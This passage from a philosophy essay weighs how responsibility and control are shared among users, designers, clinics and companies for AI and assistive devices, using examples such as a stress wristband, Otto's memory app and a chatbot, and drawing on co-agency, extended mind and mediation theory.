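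His reply doesn't show whom to hold responsible, but his theory allows a better reply. Explaining how an intention came about doesn't settle who should answer for it, just as describing people and artefacts symmetrically doesn't settle who should decide. Parents can answer for a decision even if a scan made it necessary. The theory also draws attention to those whom others might overlook, such as the designers who could have foreseen how parents would react to an enlarged image and the clinics that made scanning routine.

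Kropp and Renner acknowledge that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that someone else is responsible. They also warn that talk of intelligent technology can hide social causes. People may discuss how well the wristband works, for example, and forget that there are too few therapists.

They reply that people, not AI systems, authorise the use of AI. They add that humans can deliberately change technology, while technology can't change itself, and they cite the idea that humans have "head status". The claim that technology can't change itself is too strong, because their own wristband may learn to adjust its thresholds and coding agents now rewrite software. An agent that starts other agents also complicates the point about authorisation, although somebody authorised the first one. But a clinic that gives a child a self-adjusting wristband can still answer for that decision,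 even if nobody can explain a particular pulse.

But authorisation is often collective, and Kropp and Renner don't claim to settle how to organise responsibility. The clinic could start by naming who checks the calibration, who reviews Noah's progress, and who can end the trial.

The idea of the extended mind creates almost the opposite problem, because it could place all the responsibility on the user. If Maya's chatbot is part of her mind, its errors seem to be hers, and the company could treat a false answer as though she had misremembered something, which would make her a clear example of a moral crumple zone. But someone else can be to blame for a fault in a person's mind. A surgeon who carelessly damages a patient's memory is responsible for what the patient then forgets, and a company that supplies a defective extension could be responsible in the same way.

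### When a company can change the system

Otto's notebook stays as he left it. Suppose he replaces it with an app, and another museum pays the company that runs the app to change the address. He accepts the new entry automatically, as he accepts all the others, and goes to the wrong museum.

Clark and Chalmers could reply that the app's vulnerability doesn't disqualify it, since brains are vulnerable too. They point out that injury, sleep and intoxication can take away people's abilities, and nobody concludes that the brain is not part of the mind. But unlike an injury, a change to the app can be made by someone with a financial interest in where Otto goes. The condition of past endorsement deals with this case better, because Otto never endorsed the new address. It therefore isn't his belief, though the entries he made himself may still be.

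The extended mind thesis can even strengthen Otto's complaint. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what the thesis implies for the right to mental integrity. If the app is part of Otto's mind, a company that secretly rewrites it has tampered with his mind as well as his property.

Remote changes are a problem for Verbeek's theory because they leave people little to relate to. A hospital's scanner works in much the same way from one week to the next, so midwives can tell parents what to expect, but a chatbot's maker can change how it responds to millions of people overnight. Verbeek could reply that the company's power is one more influence towards which users should take a stance, but taking a stance doesn't give them any power over the company. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas looks at digital platforms in terms of freedom as non-domination. On this view, a person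 is unfree while someone else has unchecked power over her, even if they never use it. A user who understood the company's influence perfectly would still be unfree in this sense.

Co-agency can easily include the company, because it counts commercial interests and infrastructure as parts of the network. Kropp and Renner worry about growing reliance on proprietary devices, and about data that move to outside servers once a research project becomes a product, often without anyone noticing. Suppose the wristband's maker lowers the stress threshold so that Noah gets 30 pulses a day instead of 10, because customers who get more pulses keep their subscriptions longer. He could take the wristband off at any time, but he would have no reason to, because he would think he had become more anxious.

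Kropp and Renner reply that humans can change the system, but that doesn't help his family if those humans all work for the manufacturer. A description of the network also has to show how unequal its members are. *Instrumental succession* (2026) argues that humans and AI are already merging, and that a few powerful people and organisations are setting the terms through their commercial and technical decisions.

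### What designers would have to do

To give users control, designers would provide settings, a way to override the system and an off switch. Under mediation theory, they would also find out which decisions a technology will force on people. At an ultrasound scan, parents who tick a box to avoid hearing about the neck fold control what the examiner tells them, but they will still watch her face. A scanning mode that showed only what the examiner needs to estimate the due date would protect them better, though it might hide something they would have wanted to know. Similarly, the developers of a mail assistant would have to study whether it makes people feel that every message needs an answer, as well as whether they can edit the drafts. FutureLearn's *A Discussion about Moralising Technology* argues that technologies have always influenced behaviour, and that people who see this become responsible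 for designing the influence well.

Co-agency would require a plan for how the relationship develops, including how it ends. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes that AI assistance in virtual and augmented reality should change with the user's competence and fade as they need it less. Noah's wristband could give fewer pulses as he improves. An off switch wouldn't achieve this, because Noah may never use it if he finds the wristband comforting, and a company that sells subscriptions has little reason to wean him off it. Designers would also have to consider people who never wear the device, such as Noah's sister, who has grown up with his rules.

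On the extended mind view, continuity matters most. Otto could fully control every entry in his app and still lose much of his memory when the company discontinues the app. He would need a copy that works without the company, notice of any change, and labels that distinguish what he wrote from what the system added.

Designers can't always satisfy all these demands. Gradually withdrawing support would harm Otto, whose memory won't come back, but a device designed for lifelong use might stop Noah from recovering. To choose between temporary and permanent support, a designer has to know whether the person could regain the ability and whether he wants to.
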